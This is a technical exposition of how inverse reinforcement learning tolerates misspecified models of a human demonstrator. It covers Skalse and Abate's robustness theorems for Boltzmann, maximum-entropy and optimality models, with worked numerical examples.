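With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and redistribution has no effect. Two triples are therefore order-equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Since f determines the triple up to an added constant, it meets the ambiguity condition and the composition test applies. A transformation t that maps every triple to an order-equivalent one multiplies each triple by some positive number c, which may depend on the triple, and adds a constant. Under f∘t, the demonstrator chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(cr). So f is order-robust only to demonstrators who follow the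 exponential formula with some positive β, and to all of them, even if β varies with the reward.

Optimum-equivalence allows many more choices of t, which can be any change that preserves the set of best actions. So f is optimum-robust to every other demonstrator who takes all three actions with positive probability and whose most frequent actions are exactly the best ones.

The table applies the test to eight demonstrators when the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0). It lists each demonstrator's policy and the reward the learner infers, with the constant chosen so that the third action has reward 0. Tied actions have equal probability.

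| Demonstrator (g) | Policy | Inferred reward | Is f order-robust? | Is f optimum-robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula, β = 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (2, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential formula, β = 1 + 2 × (largest reward − smallest) | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | (3, 1.5, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Follows f 90% of the time, picks at random otherwise | 0.489, 0.310, 0.201 | (0.889, 0.433, 0) | No | Yes |
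| Best action 60%, middle 30%, worst 10% | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (1.79, 1.10, 0) | No | Yes |
| Best action 80%, the others 10% each | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (2.08, 0, 0) | No | Yes |
| Follows f, but as if the second action paid 0.2 more | 0.474, 0.351, 0.174 | (1, 0.7, 0) | No | No |
| Follows f, but with all rewards reversed | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | (−1, −0.5, 0) | No | No |
| Always takes the best action | 1, 0, 0 | None fits | No | No |

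The demonstrator in the second row takes more care when more is at stake. The learner's model leaves this out, so the learner overestimates the size of the rewards, but it still orders the policies correctly.

The demonstrator who chooses by rank (60%, 30%, 10%) shows that ranking the actions correctly isn't enough. The learner gets the order of the three actions right but can still misjudge mixtures of them. A policy that takes the first action 55% of the time and the third 45% of the time has an average true reward of 0.55, which is better than the 0.5 from always taking the second. Under the inferred reward, the mixture is worth about 0.99 and the second action 1.10, so the learner would choose the worse policy.

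The occasional lapses in the third row do much less damage. The second reward should be exactly half the first, and the learner puts it at 49%. This still violates the definition, which doesn't account for the size of the error, so a demonstrator who lapses one time in ten fails the test just like one who wants the opposite of what the learner infers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, addresses this by replacing the classes with a distance between rewards.

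When the demonstrator has a bias of 0.2 towards the second action, the inferred reward in the table still gives the right best action. But the model f is not optimum-robust to this bias, because the condition must hold for every reward. If the true reward were (1, 0.9, 0), the learner would infer (1, 1.1, 0) and pick the wrong action.

Habits can cause problems here too, as they do for the optimality model. If the demonstrator who takes the best action 80% of the time always favoured the first action when facing (1, 1, 0), f would no longer be optimum-robust. The definition assumes that each reward determines exactly one policy, but here the reward doesn't determine which of two equally good actions the demonstrator favours. For such cases, Skalse and Abate propose requiring f to be robust to every g that picks one of the permitted policies for each reward. This requirement is stricter, but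 the learner then doesn't need to know how the demonstrator breaks ties.

### A wrong model cannot recover what the behaviour does not reveal

Two of the failures in the table would have happened with any model of the demonstrator. The demonstrator who chooses by rank and the one who takes the best action 80% of the time each behave the same way whether the reward is (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0.9, 0). These two rewards order policies differently, so no learner could work out the right order from the behaviour.

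Skalse and Abate prove in general that if f is P-robust to misspecification with g, then g itself meets the ambiguity condition. To see why, suppose that g produces the same policy for R₁ and R₂. By the range condition, f produces this policy for some reward R₃. The matching condition then puts R₃ in the same class as both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ are in the same class. Therefore, if a learner with the correct model g could not be sure of finding the right class, a learner with a wrong model can't be sure of it either.

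The demonstrator with lapses, the one biased towards the second action and the one with reversed rewards each behave differently for any two rewards that differ by more than an additive constant. A learner with the right model would therefore recover the order of all policies, so any error in that order comes entirely from the wrong model.

Tolerance is therefore often mutual. If f is P-robust to misspecification with g, and the two models can produce exactly the same policies, then g is P-robust to misspecification with f. Swapping f and g doesn't change the matching condition, the range condition holds because the ranges are equal, and g meets the ambiguity condition, as shown above. For instance, a learner that assumes β = 1 tolerates a demonstrator with β = 2, and a learner that assumes β = 2 tolerates one with β = 1. Skalse and Abate point out that there are therefore families of models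 that all tolerate one another.

If two models have different ranges, at most one can be robust to the other. The exponential model is optimum-robust to a demonstrator who takes the best action 80% of the time. But a learner that assumes the 80% rule cannot fit any reward function to a demonstrator who chooses with probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

### Tolerance requires spare detail

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that meets the ambiguity condition tolerates no errors if and only if its ambiguity equals P. The 80% rule therefore tolerates no errors when P is optimum-equivalence, because its policies show only which actions are best, which makes its ambiguity equal to P.

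If the ambiguity of f equals P, f tolerates no departure from the model. In this case, f produces exactly one policy for each class, and no two classes share a policy. If g differs from f for some reward R, then g(R) is either a policy that f can't produce, which violates the range condition, or the policy of another class, which leads the learner to the wrong class.

If instead f makes finer distinctions than P, there are two rewards in the same class for which f gives different policies. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f everywhere else. The learner will mistake each reward for the other, but this doesn't matter because they are equivalent. So f tolerates at least one error.

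A model can therefore tolerate errors only if it records details of the reward that don't matter for P, and it tolerates exactly the errors that corrupt only these details. The exponential model records how large the gaps between rewards are. The learner can be wrong about the overall size of the gaps because it doesn't affect the order of policies. For the choice of the best action, the relative size of the gaps doesn't matter either, which is why the last column of the table has more passes than the one before it.

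Skalse and Abate conclude that most well-behaved models should tolerate some errors. This is true, but the lemma guarantees tolerance only of an artificial error in which a demonstrator swaps two policies. Whether a model tolerates errors that real people make depends on which details it records. Skalse and Abate also write that less ambiguous models should be less robust, which looks like a slip. Among the models that meet the ambiguity condition, the most ambiguous tolerate no errors, and a model that records more detail allows more harmless errors.

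### Errors carry over to everything computed from the model

The last lemma concerns further computation on the output, such as turning a Q-function into a policy. If f is not P-robust to misspecification with g, and f can produce everything that g can, then h∘f is not P-robust to misspecification with h∘g for any such computation h.

Since the range condition holds, f must violate one of the other three, and that condition still fails after applying h. If f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two rewards in different classes, then h gives the same result for both, so the matching condition still fails. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two rewards in different classes, the ambiguity condition still fails for the same reason. If f and g are the same function, they are still the same after applying h. The range condition is necessary because h might discard the feature of the data that f could not explain.

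If a mistake about the environment would mislead a learner given the demonstrator's whole Q-function, it would also mislead a learner given only the policy computed from it. As with ambiguity, one proof about Q-functions therefore covers every policy computed from them.

The reverse is not true, because a computation can remove tolerance. In the three-action problem, a learner that assumes β = 1 and observes the full policy of a demonstrator with β = 2 recovers the correct order of all policies. If it observed only the demonstrator's most frequent action, it could not recover that order even with the correct β.

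## Errors tolerated when the demonstrator is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality reads the gaps between optimal Q-values off the ratios between action frequencies. If it also sets V* to zero in every state, it arrives at this reward:

R_H(s, a) = (1/β) · log( π(a | s) / maxₐ' π(a' | s) )

Any policy that takes every action with positive probability, whatever produced it, is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so it can never contradict the Boltzmann-rational model. One such function gives the most frequent action in each state a reward of 0 and gives less frequent actions suitable negative rewards.

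In the two-branch example the true reward has two gaps that matter, 0.09 between left and right in s0 and 1 between a and b in s_L. Compared with the best plan, a policy loses

loss = 0.09·(1 − p) + 0.9·1·p·(1 − q)

where p is again the probability of going left and q the probability of choosing a. Always going right loses 0.09. Always going left and then picking b by mistake a fraction e of the time loses 0.9·e. Going left is therefore the better plan if the agent's error rate in s_L is below 10%, and going right is better above that.

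This break-even error rate is the gap in s0 divided by 0.9 times the gap in s_L. A learned reward with a different break-even rate ranks some policies in the wrong order.

### A wrong noise level does no harm to the ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model with a fixed β is order-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is another Boltzmann model, whose β may be any positive function of the reward.

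The proof applies the composition test, as in the one-state problem. The Boltzmann model meets the ambiguity condition, so the demonstrators it tolerates are those of the form f∘t, where t shapes, redistributes and scales each reward. Shaping and redistribution leave the optimal advantages A* alone, and scaling by c multiplies them all by c. The demonstrator f∘t therefore chooses actions with probability proportional to

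exp(β · c(R) · A*(s, a))

which is the Boltzmann formula with β·c(R) in place of β. Since c(R) can be any positive number for each reward, β·c(R) can be too. The advantages on both sides come from the true environment, so a wrong discount factor is a different kind of error.

Suppose the demonstrator has β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 2. The demonstrator goes left with probability 0.522, and the learner infers a gap of 0.045 from the log-ratio of 0.09. In s_L it infers a gap of 0.5 where the true gap is 1. Both inferred gaps are half their true size, so every loss is also halved and the break-even error rate stays at 10%.

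A learner used only to rank policies can therefore fix β at 1, whatever its true value. The scale of the learned reward is then arbitrary, which matters when the rewards of several people are added together. If Anna has β = 1, Ben has β = 3 and the learner assumes β = 1 for both, Ben's reward comes out three times too large. Each learned reward still ranks policies correctly for that person, but a planner that maximises their sum gives Ben's preferences three times the weight they should have.

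Skalse and Abate's 2023 version of the theorem allows the learner's assumed β to depend on the reward as well, which is slightly too general. For example, a learner might assume that β equals 1 divided by the largest gap between optimal Q-values in any state. Under this model, the best action in a state is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the worst. A demonstrator with a constant β of 1 and a gap of 5 picks the better action about 148 times as often as the worse one. No reward explains that under the learner's model, so the range condition fails even though the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The 2024 theorem avoids the problem by holding the assumed β fixed.

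The one error the model tolerates is an error of scale, and Skalse and Abate argue that other models should behave in the same way. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy, and suppose rescaling the reward does not change the policy. Then R, R/10, R/100 and so on all give the same policy. These rewards shrink towards zero, so by continuity the all-zero reward gives that policy too. This holds for every R, so the model predicts the same policy whatever the demonstrator wants.

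The output of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the scale of the reward, at least for some rewards, and the model can safely get that scale wrong. Those rewards could all be close to zero, but Skalse and Abate find such a model somewhat unnatural.

### The noise level must be the same in every state

The theorem lets β depend on the reward in any way, but for a given reward, β must be the same throughout the environment. People are unlikely to be equally careful at every step. Suppose the demonstrator has β = 1 in s0 and β = 3 in s_L, and the learner assumes β = 1 throughout. The learner infers the gap in s0 correctly but infers a gap of 3 in s_L.

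The best plan is still to go left and choose a. An agent that always goes left and then chooses a 95% of the time has a true loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045, half the 0.09 that "always right" loses. Under the learned reward, the agent's loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.135, while "always right" still loses 0.09, so the ranking reverses. The break-even error rate falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the learner misranks every agent whose error rate lies between the two. Assuming a different β wouldn't help, because it would rescale both gaps together.

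In the one-state problem of the previous section, the Boltzmann model tolerated a demonstrator who took more care when more was at stake. With several states, whether it does so depends on how the demonstrator judges the stakes. If they set a single β from the reward as a whole, the ordering is still correct. If they judge the stakes separately in each state, with β = 1 + 2 × (the gap in that state), then β is 1.18 in s0 and 3 in s_L. The learned losses are then 0.106 for "always right" and 0.135 for "left, then a 95% of the time", and the order is wrong again. The second kind of care seems to me the more natural description of people.

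Pooling data from several people causes a similar problem. Suppose they all have the same reward, but half have β = 1 and half have β = 3. The model tolerates either group alone, but the average of two Boltzmann policies is not usually a Boltzmann policy. Among the pooled choices, 54.5% in s0 are for left and 84.6% in s_L are for a, and the break-even rate is 11.7%. This error is small, but it is still a failure by the definition.

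The exponential formula may also be wrong. For example, a demonstrator might add a normally distributed error to each optimal Q-value and pick the action with the highest total. If the difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 1, the demonstrator goes left 53.6% of the time and chooses action a 84.1% of the time. The learner infers gaps of 0.144 and 1.668, which give a break-even rate of 9.6%. The resulting error would change few decisions.

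Random slips are harder to judge, because the damage depends on how careful the demonstrator is otherwise. Let the demonstrator follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and pick an action at random on the other 10% of steps. At β = 1 this hardly matters:

| | Break-even error rate with no slips | Break-even error rate with 10% random slips |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10% | 10.2% |
| β = 10 | 10% | 30% |

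At β = 10 the demonstrator would almost never choose b on purpose, but slips make them choose it 5% of the time. So however bad b is, the log-ratio from which the learner infers the gap can't exceed log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, when it should be 10. The slips distort the smaller gap in s0 much less. The learner therefore underestimates how bad a serious mistake is compared with a minor one, and would send an agent with a 20% error rate left, where it loses 0.18, instead of right, where it would lose 0.09.

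### For the optimal policies, only the most frequent actions matter

For the weaker standard, let F be the class of all demonstrators who take every action with positive probability in every state and whose most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, so that tied optimal actions are equally probable. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model in F can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability, it is optimum-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is also in F and differs from the model. This applies to the Boltzmann model, which is in F and can produce every such policy by the recipe at the start of this section.

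To see that the model tolerates everything in F, suppose f(R₁) = g(R₂) with f and g both in F. The most frequent actions in this shared policy are the optimal actions under R₁, because f is in F, and under R₂, because g is in F. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies. The same argument with f in place of g gives the ambiguity condition, and the range condition holds because f can produce every positive policy.

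To show that it tolerates no other errors, suppose f is optimum-robust to g and take any reward R. By the range condition, g(R) has positive probabilities and equals f(R') for some reward R'. By the matching condition, R' has the same optimal actions as R. Since f is in F, the most frequent actions under g(R) are the optimal actions under R', and therefore under R. So g is in F.

This argument does not use the exponential formula. F contains Boltzmann demonstrators with any β, even one that varies from state to state. It also contains the pooled group, the demonstrator with normal errors and the one with random slips. Finally, it contains people who choose the best action only slightly more often than the others, and people who choose the second-best action less often than the worst.

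A demonstrator who takes the best action 95% of the time and splits ties evenly is in F as well. In the example, they go left 95% of the time and choose a 95% of the time, and they toss a coin in s_R and in the final state. With β = 1 the learner infers a gap of log(19) ≈ 2.94 in both s0 and s_L. Going left and choosing a is still the best plan, but the other policies are badly out of order:

| Policy | True loss | Learned loss |
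|---|---|---|
| Always left, then a | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.09 | 2.94 |
| Always left, then b | 0.9 | 2.65 |

The learned reward now ranks "always left, then b" above "always right", which is nearly the best policy but comes last under this reward. This happens because the learner treats every mistake as equally bad, and the mistake in s_L counts for less since it comes one step later. Following this reward, an agent that chooses b 30% of the time would go left and earn 0.63, although it could have earned 0.81 by going right. As with the 80% rule in the one-state problem, no model of the demonstrator could have prevented this.

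The result about optimal policies also has limited value, because in every state the optimal actions under the learned reward are the demonstrator's most frequent ones. Anyone who knows the demonstrator's full policy could therefore find the same plan without a reward function, by choosing the most frequent action in each state. In the environment where it was learned, the reward is more useful than this method only if it also ranks suboptimal policies correctly, and it ranks some of them wrongly when the demonstrator is outside the Boltzmann family.

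### When the commonest choice is not the best one

The weaker standard can fail even if the demonstrator usually errs in only one state. Suppose the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 in s0 but chooses b in s_L 60% of the time. The learner concludes that b is better than a by log(1.5) ≈ 0.405. The best plan under the learned reward is to go left and choose b, which earns a true reward of 0, the lowest possible in the example.

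Milder habits can have the same effect. The slips in the earlier example were spread evenly over the actions, so they couldn't change which action was most frequent. Slips in s0 might instead all go to the right, perhaps because that button is nearest the demonstrator's hand. With β = 1 and slips on 10% of steps, the demonstrator then goes left 47% of the time, and the learner concludes that right is better by about 0.12. At β = 1, a 10% slip rate in one direction reverses any preference smaller than about 0.22 between two actions. Larger preferences survive, but the model still fails the definition, which covers every possible reward.

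A careful demonstrator can also fall outside F. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator ignores their own later mistakes, but one who anticipates them, with β = 1, would value going left at 0.9 × 0.731 = 0.658 and going right at 0.81. If they apply the exponential formula to these values, they go left 46.2% of the time. The learner infers that right is better by 0.152, and a planner that optimises the learned reward goes right and gets 0.81 instead of 0.9. Going right is the better choice for this person, given how often they will slip in s_L, but the learned reward wrongly makes it the better choice for an agent that never slips. An entropy-maximising demonstrator can fail in a similar way.

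Uneven tie-breaking also violates the definition, though it does much less damage. Actions c and d in s_R both give a reward of 0.9, but if the demonstrator picks c 80% of the time, the learner infers that d is worse by log(4) ≈ 1.39. The true and learned rewards then have different optimal policies, because every mixture of c and d in s_R is optimal under the true reward and only c is optimal under the learned reward.

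A planner that optimises the learned reward still acts optimally under the true reward here. In each state it takes one of the demonstrator's most frequent actions, which are all optimal even though they don't include every optimal action. The same holds whenever the demonstrator breaks ties unevenly. The weaker standard requires the two sets of optimal policies to match exactly, but planning only requires that every policy optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one.

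The learned reward does harm when the planner's first choice is unavailable. An agent that goes right and can only take d loses 0.09, but under the learned reward it appears to lose 0.09 + 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.34. Exact ties arise whenever the person doesn't care about some detail of how a task gets done, and people settle such details by habit.

### Actions the demonstrator never takes

The class F excludes any demonstrator who never takes some action, such as an optimal one who always goes left and always chooses a. This is the range condition again, which Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without. For example, an algorithm might replace every zero probability with 1%. It would then infer a gap of log(99) ≈ 4.6 in both s0 and s_L, and the best plan would still be to go left and choose a. A Bayesian learner whose prior makes very large rewards unlikely would do something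 similar.

The size of the replacement hardly affects which policies are inferred to be optimal, because the most frequent of n actions has a probability of at least 1/n, and any replacement smaller than that leaves the most frequent actions the most probable. These algorithms should therefore recover the optimal policies from any demonstrator whose most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones, even if the demonstrator never takes the others. The replacement can affect the ordering of the remaining policies, since the inferred gap for a missing action depends mainly on the value the programmer chose.

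The requirement of positive probability also ensures that a learner with unlimited data sees the demonstrator's choices in every reachable state, because a policy that takes every action with positive probability visits all of them. The demonstrator who always goes left never visits s_R. If c gave a reward of 0.9 and d gave none, the demonstrations would look the same, so the learner would have to guess which action is better there. Replacing zeros doesn't fix this, because an unvisited state has no action frequencies. Dropping the requirement is safe only if the learner sees the demonstrator's choices in every state, for instance because some demonstrations start in each one.

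### Common deviations compared

The table lists the deviations for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. The second column gives the break-even error rate in s_L under the learned reward. Under the true reward, this rate is 10%. The last two columns give the theorems' results, which apply to all rewards, not just the example's.

| The demonstrator | Break-even error rate | Order-robust? | Optimum-robust? |
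|---|---|---|---|
| Has a different β from the assumed one | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Has a β that depends on the reward as a whole | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Has β = 1 in s0 and β = 3 in s_L | 3.3% | No | Yes |
| Is a pooled group, half with β = 1 and half with β = 3 | 11.7% | No | Yes |
| Adds normal errors to the Q-values | 9.6% | No | Yes |
| Has β = 1 and slips at random on 10% of steps | 10.2% | No | Yes |
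| Has β = 10 and slips at random on 10% of steps | 30% | No | Yes |
| Takes the best action 95% of the time and splits ties evenly | None, left always looks better | No | Yes |
| Breaks ties unevenly in s_R | 10% if the agent picks c in s_R | No | No, but a planner loses nothing |
| Slips on 10% of steps, always to the right | None, right always looks better | No | No |
| Allows for their own later mistakes | None, right always looks better | No | No |
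| Usually chooses b in s_L | Reversed: left looks better only if the agent picks b more than 75% of the time | No | No |

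## Errors tolerated when the demonstrator is assumed to be entropy-maximising or optimal

A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy (MCE) also infers rewards from action frequencies. If it sets the soft value V_soft to zero in every state, it arrives at the logarithmic reward met earlier:

R_H(s, a) = α · log π(a | s)

Each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, so a plan scores well if the demonstrator is likely to carry out all of it. In the two-branch example with α = 1, an MCE demonstrator goes left with probability 0.437 and then picks a with probability 0.731, so about 32% of runs go left and then a. The 56% of runs that go right split evenly between c and d, at 28% each. "Left, then a" is therefore the most likely plan. With discounting, it scores higher than "right, then c" by 0.09, the true margin.

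The formula gives a reward function for any policy that takes every action with positive probability. Like a Boltzmann learner, an MCE learner can therefore always find a reward function that fits such a policy, whether or not its model of the demonstrator is right.

### Only a wrong entropy weight preserves the ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that the MCE model with weight α is order-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is also an MCE model. The weight in g may be any positive function of the reward.

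An MCE policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which preserve the ordering, so the composition test applies. The model tolerates exactly the demonstrators who follow it for a shaped, redistributed and rescaled version of their reward. Together these changes multiply the expected return by some positive c and add a constant, so such a demonstrator maximises

c · J(π) + constant + α · (discounted entropy of π)

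Dividing by c and dropping the constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the demonstrator also maximises J(π) plus α/c times the entropy. This is the MCE model with weight α/c, and c can be any positive number for each reward. (The published proof multiplies α by c instead of dividing, but the result still holds because c is arbitrary.) The learner's weight must be fixed for the same reason that the assumed β must be fixed in the Boltzmann theorem.

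Suppose the demonstrator has α = 1 and the learner assumes α = 2. The learner then doubles every logarithm, so it infers that "left, then a" beats "always right" by 0.18 and that a beats b by 2. Under these inferred rewards, going left is still the better plan for any agent that chooses b by mistake less than 10% of the time, and that break-even rate is correct.

As with β, the weight must be the same in every state. Suppose the demonstrator takes more care in s_L, with a weight of 1/3 there and 1 everywhere else. They go left 37.3% of the time and choose a 95.3% of the time. A learner that assumes α = 1 in every state infers that "left, then a" is better than "always right" by 0.061 and that a is better than b by 3. The learner identifies the best plan correctly, but its break-even error rate is 2.3% instead of 10%. It would therefore send agents with error rates between 2.3% and 10% to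 the right when they should go left.

### Reusing the reward with a fixed entropy weight

A wrong entropy weight α is harmless when policies are ranked by expected reward alone, but it can do harm when the ranking also includes the entropy bonus.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The expert maximises reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps. The paper normally assumes that the learner knows the entropy weight, but an appendix drops this assumption. An expert whose weight differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like an expert with the assumed weight and a rescaled reward, so the learner recovers the rescaled reward.

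They then score the learned reward by the policy that maximises it plus an entropy bonus at the assumed weight. This policy is the expert's own, so it falls short of the ideal by as much as the expert does. For a small enough mismatch, they bound the shortfall by a constant times (η_E/η − 1)², where η_E and η are the inverses of the true and assumed weights. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not this shortfall.

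In the two-branch example, suppose the demonstrator has α = 0.5 but the learner assumes α = 1. The learned reward is twice the true one. A planner that maximises it without an entropy bonus goes left and chooses a, which is correct. A planner that adds a bonus with weight 1 copies the demonstrator and goes left 41.8% of the time. If the objective is the true reward plus a bonus with weight 1, this policy scores only 0.026 less than the best possible.

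Besides a wrong weight, their analysis allows any expert who acts as though they had a slightly different reward, as long as the same substitute reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A Boltzmann-rational expert generally fails this condition because the substitute reward depends on the transition probabilities.

### Boltzmann and MCE learners mislead each other

The Boltzmann and MCE models leave the same ambiguity about the reward and produce the same set of policies. But they match rewards to policies differently, so a learner that assumes the wrong model infers the wrong reward.

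For a given reward, let B(s) be the amount by which the soft value of a state exceeds the soft Q-value of its best action:

B(s) = α · log Σₐ exp((Q_soft(s, a) − maxₐ' Q_soft(s, a')) / α)

This bonus is close to zero if one action is much better than the others, and it reaches α times the logarithm of the number of actions if all are equally good. The soft Bellman equation then becomes

Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γB(S') + γ maxₐ' Q_soft(S', a')]

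which is the ordinary Bellman equation for the reward R + γB(s'). The MCE policy for R is therefore the Boltzmann policy for R + γB(s') with β = 1/α. A Boltzmann learner that watches an MCE demonstrator infers the true reward plus an imaginary payment for reaching states with several good options.

In the example, B is 0.313 in s_L and 0.693 in s_R. After discounting, the difference is 0.342, which equals the extra reward for going right that misled the Boltzmann learner when it first learned from this demonstrator.

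The opposite error occurs when an MCE learner watches a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The learner wrongly assumes that the demonstrator values keeping options open. When the demonstrator goes right about as often as left, the learner attributes this partly to the options in s_R and infers that the reward there is low.

With the original reward, this exaggerates the advantage of going left but leaves the best plan unchanged. The error does change the plan if the reward for both actions in s_R is raised from 0.9 to 1.05. Going right is then worth 0.945 and going left 0.9, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 goes right 51.1% of the time. An MCE learner with α = 1 subtracts 0.342 from the log-ratio of 0.045 and infers that left is better by 0.297. A planner that follows the learned reward therefore goes left and gets 0.9 instead of 0.945.

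The table shows both learners with three demonstrators, including the careful demonstrator from the previous section, who allows for their own later mistakes. Each number is the advantage of "left, then a" over "always right", so a negative number means going right is better.

| Reward in s_R | Demonstrator | True advantage of left | Boltzmann learner infers | MCE learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
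| 0.9 | Boltzmann-rational | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.432 |
| 0.9 | MCE | 0.090 | −0.252 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | Allows for later mistakes | 0.090 | −0.152 | 0.190 |
| 1.05 | Boltzmann-rational | −0.045 | −0.045 | 0.297 |
| 1.05 | MCE | −0.045 | −0.387 | −0.045 |
| 1.05 | Allows for later mistakes | −0.045 | −0.287 | 0.055 |

The two learners always differ by 0.342, because all three demonstrators behave the same way in s_L and s_R. The MCE learner finds the correct plan for the careful demonstrator when left is best, and the Boltzmann learner finds it when right is best, so neither model can be relied on for that demonstrator.

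The disagreement disappears in the one-state problem, where the two models are identical, and it shrinks as the demonstrator becomes less random. At α = 0.1, the bonuses favour right by only 0.062, and a Boltzmann learner with β = 10 correctly infers that left is better. But the learner infers an advantage of 0.028, so the break-even error rate is 3.1% and it still ranks some policies wrongly.

### Why the condition for optimal policies is hard to state

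The Boltzmann model is optimum-robust to an error if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. Skalse and Abate give no similarly simple condition for the MCE model. The composition test shows only that the MCE model tolerates g if, for every reward R, the policy g(R) is the MCE policy of some reward with the same optimal policies as R. They thought this would be hard to turn into an intuitive property of g and didn't state it as a theorem.

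By the formula at the start of this section, the MCE model tolerates g if rewarding each action with the logarithm of its probability under g(R) always gives the same optimal policies as R. This holds provided that g takes every action with positive probability and differs from the model.

This can't be checked one state at a time. In the two-branch example, suppose the demonstrator chooses c and d equally often, and does the same with the two actions in the final state. If they choose a 73.1% of the time, the learner infers that left is best whenever they go left more than 41.5% of the time. That threshold falls to 35.9% if they choose a 95% of the time, and rises to just under 50% if they choose a only slightly more often than b. The learner can draw opposite conclusions from the same frequency of going left, depending on what the demonstrator does afterwards.

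The threshold shifts because the MCE learner compares whole plans. A demonstrator who always knows what to do in s_L produces one very common plan on the left, whereas the plans on the right share their probability. Adjusting for this difference is correct if the demonstrator values open options, but not if the demonstrator chooses each action only by its optimal Q-value.

### An optimal demonstrator leaves no room for error

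The optimality model tolerates no errors. In the version that Skalse and Abate analyse, the learner sees which actions the demonstrator takes in each state but ignores how often. With two actions, the learner can see the demonstrator take only the first, only the second, or both in each state. The example has four states, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible observations.

There are also exactly 81 classes of optimum-equivalent rewards, because any combination of optimal actions is possible. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action, each class produces a different observation, and every possible observation corresponds to a class. The observation therefore carries no information about the reward beyond its class, so the model tolerates no errors.

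If the demonstrator always picks c in s_R out of habit, although d is just as good, the learner concludes that d is worse. The learner can't tell by how much, since any positive difference fits. An agent that can only take d in s_R might then avoid going right, even if it gets nothing by going left.

If the demonstrator sometimes omits an optimal action, even a correct model of this behaviour can't determine the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove this by taking a reward for which the demonstrator omits an optimal action, and a second reward under which only the observed actions are optimal. If the demonstrator takes all of those actions under the second reward, the two rewards produce the same observation but have different optimal policies. If the demonstrator omits another action, they repeat the step with a third reward. The set of observed actions gets smaller each time, so the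 process must end with two rewards that the learner can't tell apart.

The optimality model usually fails to identify the ordering of policies even when the model is correct, because 81 possible observations cannot distinguish infinitely many orderings. The exception is the problem with one state and two actions. It has three orderings and three possible observations, so every observation is needed to tell the orderings apart, and the model still tolerates no errors.

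Mistakes are even worse for this model than habits. If the demonstrator picks b once in a thousand visits to s_L, a learner with unlimited data sees both actions and infers that both are optimal, just as it would if the demonstrator picked b half the time. If the demonstrator occasionally makes each possible mistake, the learner infers that they are indifferent to everything.

### How much the ranking of the models means

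Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann model is much more tolerant than the optimality model, with MCE in between. The contrast between Boltzmann and optimality partly depends on how the learner treats data that its model rules out. A practical algorithm could assume optimality, treat the most frequent actions in each state as the demonstrator's choices, and ignore the rest. It would then recover the right optimal policies from every demonstrator whose most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. These are the same demonstrators that the Boltzmann model tolerates. So a learner that only needs the optimal policies can get the same tolerance without the exponential formula, although it would learn nothing about how to rank the other policies.

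For the ordering of policies, the Boltzmann and MCE models both tolerate only a wrong noise parameter. For the optimal policies, each tolerates some errors that the other doesn't. The Boltzmann model always tolerates a demonstrator who takes the best action in each state most often, which the MCE model sometimes doesn't, but only the MCE model tolerates every other MCE demonstrator.

The example shows the trade-off when the demonstrator again splits evenly between equally good actions and chooses a more often than b. When left is best, the Boltzmann learner gets the plan right only if the demonstrator goes left more than half the time, whereas 42% can be enough for the MCE learner. When right is best, the MCE learner is stricter than the Boltzmann learner by the same margin.

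The ranking therefore can't show which model to use for people. That depends on whether people choose their best options most often, as the Boltzmann model requires, or also favour situations that keep several options open.

### Replacing the optimal demonstrator with a bound

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the formula for the demonstrator's choices and assumes only a limit on how suboptimal the demonstrator is. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k, and the learner keeps every reward under which that demonstrator's return is at most ε_k below the best possible. With several demonstrators, it keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits.

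Such limits are meaningful only if the scale of the reward is fixed, because dividing a reward by 1,000 also divides every loss by 1,000. Kim and colleagues therefore require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions, and they multiply returns by 1 − γ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 in the two-branch example loses 0.169 relative to the best plan under the original reward, and about 0.006 under this scaling.

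Adding a demonstrator can narrow the set of rewards but never widen it. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which this set is close to the set of rewards that make the truly optimal policy π* optimal. The simpler condition is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like π* and has a small declared loss. The other condition doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal.

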